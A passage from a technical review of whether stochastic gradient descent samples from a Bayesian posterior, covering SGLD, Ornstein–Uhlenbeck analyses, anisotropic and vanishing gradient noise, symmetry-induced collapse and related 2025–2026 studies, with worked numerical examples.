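$$\theta(t+1)=\theta(t)-\frac h2\,\hat g_U(\theta(t))+\sqrt h\,z .$$

Here $\hat g_U$ is a batch estimate of the slope of the posterior's energy $U(\theta)$, $h$ is the step size, and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. The parameters move like the bead in the laser trap. The factors $h/2$ and $\sqrt h$ balance the slope against the noise, so the stationary distribution is the posterior when the slopes are exact and the steps are very small.

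Slopes estimated from batches upset this balance because they are noisy themselves. Shrinking the steps reduces this problem because batch noise falls faster than the added noise. The added noise has variance $h$, while a slope estimate with variance $V$ contributes $h^2V/4$, so making the steps ten times smaller cuts the added variance by a factor of 10 and the batch contribution by a factor of 100. The method behaves like SGD early in a run, when steps are large and batch noise dominates, and becomes a sampler as the steps shrink and the added noise dominates. For exact samples, the steps must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, or the parameters might stop short of the important regions.

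Welling and Teh tried this on a two-parameter model with 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks. They used one example per batch and made 10,000 passes through the data while the step size fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. The samples reproduced the posterior, including both peaks, very accurately. However, smaller steps take longer to explore the posterior, so the sampler slows down as it becomes more accurate.

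### The noise that is already there

Mandt and colleagues add nothing and keep the learning rate constant. In their description, training begins with a search, continues with a fairly direct approach to a minimum, and ends with the parameters wandering around it. Their result concerns only this last phase, and it rests on four assumptions:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian. This is plausible for large batches, because an average of many independent slopes tends towards a bell curve.
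2. The noise has the same covariance everywhere the parameters wander.
3. The steps are small enough to treat the path as continuous.
4. The loss is quadratic in that region, with positive curvature in every direction.

The parameters then follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a bead in a spring-like trap:

$$d\theta=-\eta A\theta\,dt+\eta\,C^{1/2}\,dW .$$

In this equation $\eta$ is the learning rate (the $\epsilon$ of the earlier SGD formula), $\theta$ is the displacement from the minimum, and the matrix $A$ holds the curvatures of the loss. The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the noise in a batch slope, and $dW$ stands for the random kicks. The stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and its covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

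$$A\Sigma+\Sigma A=\eta\,C .$$

The posterior near the minimum is also a Gaussian with the same centre, but its covariance is $A^{-1}/n$ for $n$ examples, which doesn't depend on the noise $C$. Whether the two distributions agree therefore depends on how the noise relates to the curvature.

### One parameter

With a single parameter the calculation needs no continuous approximation. If the curvature is $\lambda$ and the batch slope has noise $\xi$ with variance $C$, one step of SGD is

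$$\theta(t+1)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta(t)-\eta\,\xi .$$

The noise is independent of the current position, so the variances add. In the stationary distribution the variance $v$ is the same before and after the step:

$$v=(1-\eta\lambda)^2v+\eta^2C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{\eta\,C}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)} .$$

The posterior variance is $1/(n\lambda)$. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the curvature is 1, and the slope from a single example has noise variance 1. A batch of 100 then gives $C=0.01$, and the posterior variance is 0.0001. The match depends on the learning rate:

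| Learning rate | Variance under SGD | Divided by the posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0000100 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.000101 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.00111 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

At a learning rate of 0.02, SGD matches the posterior to about 1%. At 0.002, it samples from a tempered version in which the product of likelihood and prior is raised to a power of about 10. The learning rate therefore has to be chosen to match the posterior, since a rate chosen for fast training would match it only by luck.

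The right learning rate also depends on the size of the dataset. With a million examples, the posterior variance would fall to 0.000001, but SGD with the same learning rate and batch size would keep its variance of 0.0001. To match the posterior, the learning rate would have to fall to 0.0002. Longer training wouldn't reduce the variance, just as more generations don't sharpen the distribution of a population of fixed size.

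But plain SGD is fast where it works. At a learning rate of 0.02, each step removes 2% of the distance to the minimum on average, so the influence of the starting point fades over about 50 steps, or half a pass through the data. SGLD with a constant step size needs $h$ to be about $4\times10^{-8}$ to be as accurate in this example. Each step then removes only 0.02% of the distance, and the same fading takes about 5,000 steps, or 50 passes. The step must be this small because gradient noise is a source of error in SGLD, whereas plain SGD gets all its randomness from that noise.

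This speed is limited because successive values of $\theta$ resemble each other. In the example, about 99 steps of SGD give as much information about the average of $\theta$ as one independent draw, and a pass through the data takes 100 steps. Mandt and colleagues argue that, under optimistic assumptions, no method that relies only on batch slopes can produce more than one independent sample per pass.

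### Learning rate over batch size as a temperature

If the steps are small and a single example's slope has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance under SGD is close to $\eta\sigma^2/(2\lambda S)$, where $S$ is the batch size. A bead in a trap of stiffness $\lambda$ has variance $T/\lambda$. Treating the loss as the energy therefore gives SGD a temperature of

$$T=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta}{S} .$$

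Sampling from the posterior requires $T=1/n$, because the energy $U$ is $n$ times the average loss. In the example, a learning rate of 0.02 gives $T=0.0001$, as required. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves $T$ unchanged but raises the exact variance from 1.01 to 1.02 times the posterior's.

Many practitioners use momentum, which carries over a fraction $1-\mu$ of the previous step into the next one. Mandt and colleagues show that this divides $\eta/S$ by $\mu$ but does not change the shape of the stationary distribution. If 90% of each step carries over ($\mu = 0.1$), the matching learning rate in the example falls from 0.02 to 0.002.

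This temperature corresponds to $1/\nu$ in a finite population. We can also use it to make predictions in advance, because we can estimate $\sigma^2$ from the slopes of the loss on individual examples. But a network with many parameters has a single temperature only if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

### Two directions with different curvatures

Now suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Let the noise in a single example's slope have the same two values as its variances, so that its covariance matrix equals the curvature matrix. With 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.02, the formula gives:

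| Direction | Curvature | Noise variance per example | Variance under SGD | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1 | 1 | 0.000101 | 0.0001 |
| Flat | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000100 | 0.01 |

The data only weakly constrain the combination of parameters in the flat direction, so the posterior variance there is a hundred times larger than in the steep direction. SGD spreads equally far in both directions, because the pull towards the minimum and the variance of the noise are both a hundred times smaller in the flat direction, and these effects cancel. Someone who used SGD's spread to estimate uncertainty would put the standard deviation in the flat direction at 0.01 when it should be 0.1.

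Mandt and colleagues note that noise and curvature match in this way when the dataset is large and the data come from the model. In this case the Bayesian model is correct, but plain SGD still gets the shape of the posterior wrong unless the curvature is the same in every direction.

No single learning rate can fix this. To choose the best compromise, Mandt and colleagues minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is SGD's stationary distribution and $p$ is the posterior. For $k$ parameters the result is

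$$\eta^*=\frac{2k}{n\,\mathrm{tr}(C)},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ is the sum of the noise variances. This gives 0.02 in the example with one parameter and about 0.04 here. At 0.04 the variance is twice too large in the steep direction and about fifty times too small in the flat one. Minimising $D(p\,\|\,q)$ instead gives a learning rate of about 1. That brings the flat direction to within a factor of two but makes the variance in the steep direction about a hundred times too large.

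### Rescaling the gradient

The repair is to give each direction its own learning rate, by multiplying the batch slope by a matrix $H$ before taking the step. Mandt and colleagues show that the stationary distribution becomes the exact posterior, under their four assumptions, if

$$H=\frac2n\,C^{-1} .$$

In the example, this keeps the learning rate at 0.02 in the steep direction and raises it to 2 in the flat one. The variance is nearly proportional to the learning rate, so in the flat direction it grows about a hundredfold, to 0.0101, compared with the posterior's 0.01. Both directions now have the same temperature. The formula doesn't need the curvature, because SGD's variance and the posterior's are both proportional to $1/\lambda$.

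It needs the noise covariance matrix, which has a trillion entries for a million parameters. A version that takes less computation uses only the noise variance of each parameter and ignores correlations. In the example, this works if the steep and flat directions line up with the two parameter axes. If they lie at 45 degrees to the axes, both parameters have the same noise variance, 0.505 per example, so they get the same learning rate and this version does no better than a single learning rate.

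Another option is to average the parameters over each full pass through the data and treat each average as a sample. Displacements in a steep direction reverse quickly and mostly cancel, while those in a flat direction persist, so averaging can restore the missing difference in width if there is enough data. At a learning rate of 1 in the example, the averages have only 37% of the posterior variance in the flat direction, but with a million training examples they would have 99%.

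### Tests on three datasets

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory in 2017 on three regression problems: wine ratings (4,898 examples with 11 features), a property of proteins (45,730 examples with 8 features) and a yes-or-no label for skin (245,057 examples with 3 features). The batch size was 100 for the first two and 10,000 for skin. They fitted a Gaussian to the values that each method visited and calculated its divergence from a Gaussian approximation of the posterior:

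| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 1,000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, one rate per parameter | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full rescaling | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD, constant step size | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei had already published the same figures in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016). For scale, doubling one variance of a Gaussian produces a divergence of 0.10 to 0.15, depending on the order of comparison. With full rescaling, SGD came close to the posterior on the skin data and fairly close on the others. With a single learning rate, even the theoretically best one, it was far from the posterior on wine and protein. The comparison with SGLD also favors SGD, because SGLD ran at the largest stable step size rather than with shrinking steps.

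The covariance of the values that SGD visited did agree closely with the theory's prediction, the solution of $A\Sigma+\Sigma A=\eta C$. The experiments therefore support the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck description more strongly than the idea that ordinary SGD samples from the posterior.

On the skin data, separate rates for each parameter did worse than a single rate. This is unexpected, because a single rate is the special case in which the separate rates are all equal, so the best separate rates should do at least as well. Part of the explanation may be that the derivation treats one term as independent of the rescaling, which isn't true in general. This doesn't affect the full rescaling, since one can check directly that it gives the posterior covariance.

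An inexact posterior can still be useful. Mandt and colleagues used SGD to sample a classifier's parameters while a second process, with a decreasing learning rate, adjusted the strength of the prior. Optimising the parameters and the prior's strength together can push every parameter to zero, which sampling avoids. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits and a forest-cover dataset, the resulting priors performed about as well as those from an established Bayesian approximation. But these models, like the three regressions, are far simpler than a deep network, whose loss may not be approximately quadratic over the region that SGD visits.

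### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, state the exact variance for discrete steps. For Gaussian noise of variance 1 it is

$$\frac{\eta}{2\lambda\,(1-\eta\lambda/2)},$$

which is the formula derived above with $C=1$. The continuous approximation gives $\eta/(2\lambda)$, without the correction in brackets. The correction is 1% when $\eta\lambda$ is 0.02, doubles the variance when $\eta\lambda$ is 1, and multiplies it by ten at 1.8. At 2 the variance becomes infinite, because each step overshoots the minimum by as much as the distance it started from. The continuous approximation misses this limit entirely. Since the correction grows with the curvature, a single learning rate can be nearly exact in flat directions and badly wrong in steep ones. Mandt and colleagues had themselves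 blamed step size for the remaining mismatch on the wine data, which needed a larger learning rate because its posterior was broader.

Batch noise also remains a problem for SGLD. Mandt and colleagues had shown that SGLD with constant steps overestimates the width of the posterior. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, measured the effect of batch size on a regression with 1,000 artificial data points, 20 parameters and a known posterior. Even with steps that shrank from 0.001, the divergence from the posterior after 10,000 steps was 19.9 for batches of 8 and 0.84 for batches of 64. With all 1,000 points in every batch it was 0.058, about what sampling error alone would produce. Starting with steps a tenth as large reduced the divergence for batches of 8 to 0.48.

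Mensch and colleagues propose a sampler in which every parameter moves up or down by a fixed distance, and the slope affects only the probability of each direction. An unusually large batch slope therefore cannot cause an unusually large step. For batches of 8, this reduced one divergence from 19.9 to 6.1 and the other from 0.48 to 0.20. These are substantial improvements, but a divergence of 6.1 is still a poor match, so the method only reduces the harm from small batches.

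The rescaling repair is limited because popular optimisers recompute their rescaling from recent gradients, so it changes as the parameters move, even near a quadratic minimum, where $H$ is constant. A process that takes shorter steps in one region spends too much time there. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that many adaptive samplers omit the computationally demanding correction for this and so have the wrong stationary distribution.

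Their own method uses one adjustable step size for all parameters and weights each sample in proportion to its step size to compensate for the lingering. They prove that the remaining error is at most proportional to the step size. A small network's accuracy at classifying handwritten digits rose from 98.03% to 98.12% with a prior that favours many near-zero parameters, and barely changed with a Gaussian prior. These figures measure prediction, so they don't show how close the samples were to the posterior.

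Ozgul and colleagues use the temperature of SGD to study optimization rather than sampling. Their main theorem covers losses that are sums of separate parts, each depending on a few variables, and assumes that SGD settles about as quickly as its continuous counterpart. Under these conditions, a fixed learning rate small enough for an accurate answer can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables, because SGD gets stuck in poor minima. A gradually decreasing rate needs only polynomially many steps, because SGD can cross the barriers between minima while the temperature is high and settle as it falls. This explains why cooling helps to find the best minimum, but a sampler would have to stop cooling at the temperature of the posterior.

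## When the stationary distribution of SGD is not the posterior

The calculations for SGD near a minimum treated gradient noise as thermal noise, with the same covariance throughout the region the parameters explore. In neural networks, the noise depends on the direction, the current parameters and the data. Huang and Deng (2026) therefore warn in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that training need not have an equilibrium of the Boltzmann form.

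### How gradient noise differs from heat

Suppose the loss is level over some range of a single parameter, and the noise variance is 1 in the left half and 4 in the right half. SGD spends four times as long in the left half, because it leaves noisy places sooner. A bead in water at a uniform temperature would spend equal time in both. For one parameter and short steps, the stationary distribution is

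$$p(\theta)\propto\frac{1}{D(\theta)}\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\int\frac{L'(\theta)}{D(\theta)}\,d\theta\right),\qquad T=\frac{\eta}{2S},$$

where $D(\theta)$ is the variance of the slope for a single example, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $S$ is the batch size. If $D$ is constant, this is the Boltzmann distribution with the loss as energy. Otherwise the factor $1/D$ favours quiet places, and the noise also changes how much each slope counts.

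Noise that grows with distance from the minimum produces heavy tails, making extreme values much more common than under a bell curve. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the exact distribution for fitting a straight line through the origin. If the inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and $\eta/S=0.1$, the density far from the best slope falls as the inverse seventh power of the distance. At $\eta/S=0.5$ it falls only as the inverse cube, so the variance is infinite. The gradient noise can itself be heavy-tailed, with occasional batches causing very large steps. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, cite several studies that report this.

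The noise can also vanish. Suppose a model predicts $y=\theta x$, and the data are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). At $\theta=2$ the model fits both examples exactly, so the gradient of the loss on each is zero and SGD stops moving. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch, each step multiplies the distance from 2 by either 0.9 or 0.6, so about 0.2% of the distance typically remains after 20 steps. With a flat prior and an assumed measurement error variance of 1, the posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.45, and SGD could not reproduce that posterior at any fixed learning rate.

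Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, show the same effect in a model with many layers. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row and does nothing else. It learns a target matrix one component at a time, starting with the strongest. If $a$ is the strength the network has learned for a component and $s$ is the target strength, the noise in $a$ has variance proportional to

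$$\frac{\eta}{S}\,\big[2(s-a)^2+\sigma^2\big]\,a^{4(m-1)/m}$$

for $m$ layers, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of random errors in the training targets. With four layers and no such errors, the noise peaks when the network has learned 60% of a component, and it vanishes when the component is complete. The stationary distribution is then a single point. With errors in the targets, the noise persists and the distribution is roughly Boltzmann.

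Histograms of the strongest component at the end of training matched both predictions. Without target errors, SGD ended in a sharp peak at the correct value, and with errors of variance 0.1 it ended in a rough bell curve. The derivation assumes that the layers stay balanced and the components don't mix. Neither condition held exactly, but the pattern still appeared. The continuous-time model predicted speed much less accurately. In one comparison, it learned all the components in 30 units of time, while SGD took 200. Classifiers trained with the usual logarithmic loss are a milder case. Their noise fades but doesn't disappear, because their loss approaches zero without reaching it.

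### A free energy for a different potential

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, asked what SGD minimises if its noise isn't like heat. They assume that a unique stationary distribution $p_{ss}$ exists and define a potential from it, $\Phi=-T\ln p_{ss}$. During training, the distribution of the parameters then always lowers the free energy

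$$F(p)=\mathbb E_p[\Phi]-T\,H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$. SGD therefore trades a low average potential against a wide spread, and a larger ratio of learning rate to batch size gives more weight to the spread. Statisticians call this kind of minimisation variational inference. Here it corresponds to a uniform prior.

This part of the result holds for any process of this kind with a stationary distribution, because $F$ is, up to an additive constant, $T$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p_{ss}$, which never increases. Iwasa's theorem on free fitness uses the same fact. Chaudhari and Soatto's more substantial result is a proof that $\Phi$ agrees with the training loss, up to a constant factor, only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and at every position.

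In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, SGD spread equally far in both directions. The potential is therefore equally curved in both directions, although the loss and the posterior are both elongated along the direction of lower curvature.

Chaudhari and Soatto also claim that $\Phi$ depends only on the network and the data, so that the learning rate and batch size affect only the temperature. The formula for one parameter contradicts this when the noise varies with position. Taking $-T$ times its logarithm gives a potential that contains $T\ln D(\theta)$, so changing the learning rate also changes the shape of the potential.

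Their measurements show that the noise has preferred directions. In small networks trained on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR collections of small colour photographs, the noise covariance had a rank between 0.3% and 2% of the number of parameters, so batches produced no measurable noise in nearly all directions. A low rank is partly unavoidable, because the slopes of $n$ examples can span at most $n$ directions. The strength of the noise in each of its directions hardly changed between 20% and 100% of training, and Chaudhari and Soatto infer from this that the noise is nearly independent of the weights. But two covariance matrices can have the same strengths in different directions, so this is weak evidence that the noise stays constant.

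### A circulating current

Directional noise can also break detailed balance. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along $\theta_1$ and 3 along $\theta_2$. The gradient noise has variance 1 in each direction and a correlation of 0.8 between them, so it usually pushes both parameters the same way. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 10% of the displacement in $\theta_1$ and 30% in $\theta_2$.

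A typical disturbance pushes the parameters out along the diagonal, to the upper right or lower left. In both cases $\theta_2$ recovers first, so the return path runs below the diagonal from the upper right and above it from the lower left. Both excursions go clockwise. The distribution stays the same while probability circulates within it, like the token that moves from A to B to C and back to A.

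The current can be detected from averages over successive steps. In the stationary state, the average product of the two displacements is 0.0216. The average product of $\theta_1$ now and $\theta_2$ one step later is 70% of this, or 0.0151, while that of $\theta_2$ now and $\theta_1$ one step later is 90%, or 0.0195. Under detailed balance these two lagged averages would be equal, because running the process backwards swaps them. The stationary distribution also has the wrong shape, with a correlation of 0.67 between two parameters that are uncorrelated in the posterior.

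Chaudhari and Soatto overstate the result when they conclude that noise which isn't isotropic always produces such a current. If the noises in $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ were uncorrelated, each parameter would fluctuate independently and nothing would circulate, even if one noise were a hundred times stronger than the other. Itin (2026) proves in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* that, for a quadratic loss with Gaussian noise, detailed balance holds if and only if the curvature matrix and the noise matrix commute, which means that they share a set of perpendicular axes. When groups of weights take steps of different lengths, the condition applies to matrices rescaled by those lengths.

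Chaudhari and Soatto give a more extreme example with two wells separated by a saddle. When they add a strong circulating force, the parameters settle into loops around the saddle instead of resting in a well. But they choose this force directly, and the total force isn't the slope of any loss function. The example shows what a strong circulating force does, but not whether gradient noise ever creates one that strong.

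Chaudhari and Soatto also looked for loops in a real training run. They trained a small network on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels for 100,000 passes through the data and discarded the first 1,000. The changes in the weights showed slow oscillations, and the weights themselves stayed correlated over very long periods. They take both as signs of loops. But a random walk along nearly flat directions would also keep the weights correlated for a long time. The slope of the full loss was still falling, by about a factor of three over the run, so the network may not have settled.

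### Noise that collapses a valley

Ziyin and colleagues study losses with a rescaling symmetry. In the simplest case, a network predicts $y=uwx$, so only the product $uw$ matters. The pairs (2, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) all give the same predictions, and the best solutions form a curved valley. If $g$ is the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product, one step of SGD is

$$u'=u-\eta\,w\,g,\qquad w'=w-\eta\,u\,g .$$

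Squaring both and subtracting makes the cross terms cancel:

$$u'^2-w'^2=(u^2-w^2)\,(1-\eta^2g^2).$$

Every batch with a nonzero slope therefore brings the sizes of $u$ and $w$ closer together, as long as the steps aren't too long. If training starts at (2, 0.5), then $u^2-w^2=3.75$. With batch slopes of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, this difference shrinks by 1% per step and is below 0.0002 after 1,000 steps. When training uses the full dataset instead, the slope is zero at the bottom of the valley, so the difference stops changing there.

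In the long run, SGD is confined to the lines where $u$ and $w$ have equal size. The posterior spreads over the whole plane and gives these lines zero probability, because a line has no area. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite in both directions. A Gaussian prior on the weights doesn't remove the mismatch, because its pull towards zero only makes SGD collapse onto these lines faster. If equal noise in all directions is added to the full gradient instead, the parameters keep diffusing along the valley. In a simulation by Ziyin and colleagues, SGD had settled after 500 steps, while the version with added noise was still spreading out.

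The collapse leaves only the product $v=uw$ to vary, which makes an exact solution possible. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1, and the targets equal the inputs plus random errors of variance 1. The loss is the squared error, and the best product is 1. With $\tau=\eta/S$ and $N(v)=2(v-1)^2+1$, which is proportional to the noise variance, the general solution becomes

$$p(v)\propto\frac{v^{-3/2}}{N(v)}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\tau}\int_1^v\frac{z-1}{z\,N(z)}\,dz\right),\qquad v>0 .$$

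Noise moves the peak of this distribution away from the product with the lowest loss:

| $\eta/S$ | Product at the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 |

Above $\eta/S=1/9$ the density is highest next to zero, and above 1/3 all the probability is at zero, so the network learns nothing. But the formula assumes short steps, and at a learning rate of 1/3 each step would overshoot the minimum, because the curvature across the valley at (1, 1) is 4. The formula is therefore more reliable for the shift at small learning rates than for the total collapse.

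Practical networks have many rescaling symmetries. For example, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of artificial neuron, outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling all its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's predictions unchanged. With many weights on each side, however, SGD balances the noise in the two groups rather than their sizes. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons on artificial data, the noise balanced precisely, but the sizes of the two layers balanced only approximately.

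Ziyin and colleagues proved the full collapse only for a minimal linear model. In other models, the balance point can move as the other weights fluctuate, so the divergence isn't necessarily infinite. The divergence also compares distributions over weights, and the collapse happens along a direction that doesn't affect predictions. The collapse still matters for anyone who wants SGD to sample weights from a posterior, and Ziyin and colleagues suggest removing such symmetries from the loss first.

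### Network weights as an ideal gas

Another symmetry comes from normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, so doubling all the weights before such a layer doesn't change the network's predictions. In a fully scale-invariant network, only the direction of the weight vector affects the predictions. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, train such networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

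The length $r$ of the weight vector settles where two effects balance. Changing the length doesn't change the loss, so the slope is always at right angles to the weights, and every step makes the vector slightly longer. The noise adds about $\eta^2\sigma^2(d-1)/r^2$ to $r^2$ per step, where $d$ is the number of weights and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance per direction at $r=1$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ removes about $2\eta\lambda r^2$. Setting the two equal gives

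$$r^4=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2(d-1)}{2\lambda}.$$

Sadrtdinov and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a pressure and $r^2/2$ as a volume. With a suitable temperature, the formula becomes the ideal gas law. If the noise is also isotropic, the distribution of directions is exactly Boltzmann, with the training loss as energy.

They tested this on a slimmed-down ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 43,692 weights. Each run took a million steps on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, or about 2,560 passes through the data. The noise strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay, mainly through their product. Given the measured noise strength, the formula still predicted the length of the weight vector well, except when the learning rate and weight decay were both large.

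A second test concerned the entropy $\mathcal S$ of the stationary distribution, which measures how widely the weights spread. The gas analogy predicts

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal S}{\partial\ln\eta}-\frac{\partial\mathcal S}{\partial\ln\lambda}=\frac{d-1}{2}.$$

After smoothing their noisy entropy estimates, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that the two sides of the equation agreed to within about 3%. The equation is what physicists call a Maxwell relation, which they derive from thermal equilibrium, so the agreement looks like evidence for a Boltzmann distribution.

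Itin showed that the 3% agreement with the Maxwell relation can't distinguish a Boltzmann distribution from any other. Suppose one doubles the weights, multiplies the learning rate by 4 and divides the weight decay by 4. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, so each gradient step is twice as long, and the fraction lost to weight decay is unchanged. If the new run uses the same batches, its weights are therefore exactly twice those of the old run at every step. Its stationary distribution has the same shape at twice the size, and its entropy is higher by $(d-1)\ln2$. The Maxwell relation expresses this scaling in terms of derivatives, and it holds for any stationary distributions that match in this way, with or without detailed balance. The agreement confirms the symmetry and the quality of the entropy estimates.

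Because the noise in these networks isn't isotropic, Sadrtdinov and colleagues use Chaudhari and Soatto's potential as the energy instead of the training loss. They have no explicit formula for this potential, so they could not check whether the networks minimise the corresponding free energy.

Itin tested for detailed balance more directly, by measuring how much the curvature along a step changes during that step. Reversing the step reverses the sign of this change, so the average must be zero if the process looks the same in both directions. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed a difference between the two directions. But Itin doesn't assume that the runs had become stationary, and a network still drifting would also look different in reverse.

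### Finite steps and nearly flat directions

Ignashin and colleagues drop continuous time and start from the individual steps of SGD. In their view, each batch has a slightly different loss landscape, and SGD rolls downhill on a new one at every step. Even the curvature then varies from batch to batch. Suppose it has mean $\lambda$ and variance $\Gamma$ along one direction, and the slope at the minimum has variance $d_0$. The variance $v$ of the parameter changes in one step to

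$$v'=\big[(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\eta^2\Gamma\big]\,v+\eta^2d_0 .$$

The variance settles only if the factor in square brackets is below 1. With $\eta=0.5$, $\lambda=1$ and $\Gamma=3.5$, the factor is 1.125, so the variance grows by at least 12.5% per step without limit. The usual continuous approximation leaves out the term $\eta^2\lambda^2$ and predicts a stationary state with variance $2d_0$, although SGD has no stationary distribution in this case.

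Ignashin and colleagues rely on the empirical observation that, in neural networks, the noise variance in each direction is roughly proportional to the curvature. Steep directions then all settle at the same variance, which is proportional to the learning rate. They tested this on a small language model with 6.6 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They started 50 independent runs from one reference point at each of three learning rates (0.001, 0.005 and 0.01) and measured the spread along the 20 steepest directions. The spread was about the same in all 20 and grew in proportion to the learning rate.

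The posterior would be narrower in the steeper of these directions, so SGD on a real language model failed in the same way as in the example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01.

In nearly flat directions there is hardly any pull back to the centre, so the theory predicts that the variance keeps growing with the number of steps. Ignashin and colleagues observed this in a smaller model trained on Shakespeare, but their larger test covered only steep directions. If the curvature is small but positive, the growth eventually stops, though with a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.00001 this takes on the order of five million steps.

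### Does training reach a stationary distribution?

Practitioners train most networks with a learning rate that falls over time, and they stop when the results are good enough. Chaudhari and Soatto concede that practical training lasts only a few passes through the data, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that a constant learning rate is rare in practice.

Suppose the learning rate in the two-direction example falls linearly from 0.02 to zero over 10,000 steps, with batches of 100 from 10,000 examples. The influence of the starting point fades as $e^{-\lambda A}$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature and $A$ is the sum of the learning rates, here 100.

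| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the initial displacement left | practically 0 | 37% |
| Final variance due to noise | 0.0000063 | 0.000046 |
| Posterior variance | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

In the steep direction, the starting point no longer affects the result, but the noise shrinks toward the end of training and produces a variance only 6% as large as the posterior's. In the flat direction, a third of the initial displacement remains (47% if training stops halfway), and the noise produces only 0.5% of the posterior variance. The resulting distribution is not the stationary distribution for the initial learning rate or any later one.

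The posterior is also widest in the flat directions, so SGD moves slowest in the directions a sampler most needs to explore. Evolving populations have a similar difficulty, even with short DNA sequences. A theorem about the stationary distribution of SGD can still describe the steep directions during a long period at a constant learning rate, but not the whole weight vector of a finished network.

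### Long training and weak noise

Some theorists replace SGD with Langevin dynamics, in which the parameters follow the full-batch gradient plus thermal noise. They calculate the long-run distribution and then let the temperature approach zero. The result may not describe training without noise, because taking the long-time limit before the zero-temperature limit can give a different answer from taking them in the reverse order.

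In the model with the product $uw$, training without noise and with very short steps never changes $u^2-w^2$, so a run that starts in the valley at (2, 0.5) stays there. With SGD noise, however weak, a long enough run ends with $u$ and $w$ equal in size, which in the limit of vanishing noise gives (1, 1). The result therefore depends on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the training time goes to infinity. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that one can't treat SGD as full-gradient training with a small correction, because even a tiny correction has unlimited time to accumulate.

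Barriers between valleys have the same effect in Langevin dynamics. The time to cross a barrier of height 1 at temperature $T$ grows roughly as $e^{1/T}$, which is about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.1 and about $10^{43}$ at 0.01. At low temperature, the long-run distribution concentrates in the deepest valley, wherever the run began. But any run of realistic length at a temperature of 0.01 stays in the valley where it started, as noiseless training does.

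Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, study a model in which this could matter. It is a network with a single attention layer, the component that determines which other words a language model uses at each position, and its task is to copy the previous symbol in a sequence. They calculate the posterior over attention patterns and find that it has two competing peaks in the standard version of attention. At one peak the network gives little extra weight to the previous symbol, and at the other it focuses on that symbol. The most probable pattern jumps from the first peak to the second when the training data reach about 300 sequences.

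The first peak doesn't disappear at that point, so a noiseless run that started near it could stay there even with more data. Lavie and colleagues therefore treat which pattern the posterior favours and whether an optimiser reaches it as separate questions. They found the transition both when they sampled from the posterior and when they trained with Adam, a popular variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. The experiment with Adam was needed to show that, for this small network, the posterior was a good guide to the result of ordinary training.

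## Comparing trained networks with a Bayesian posterior over functions

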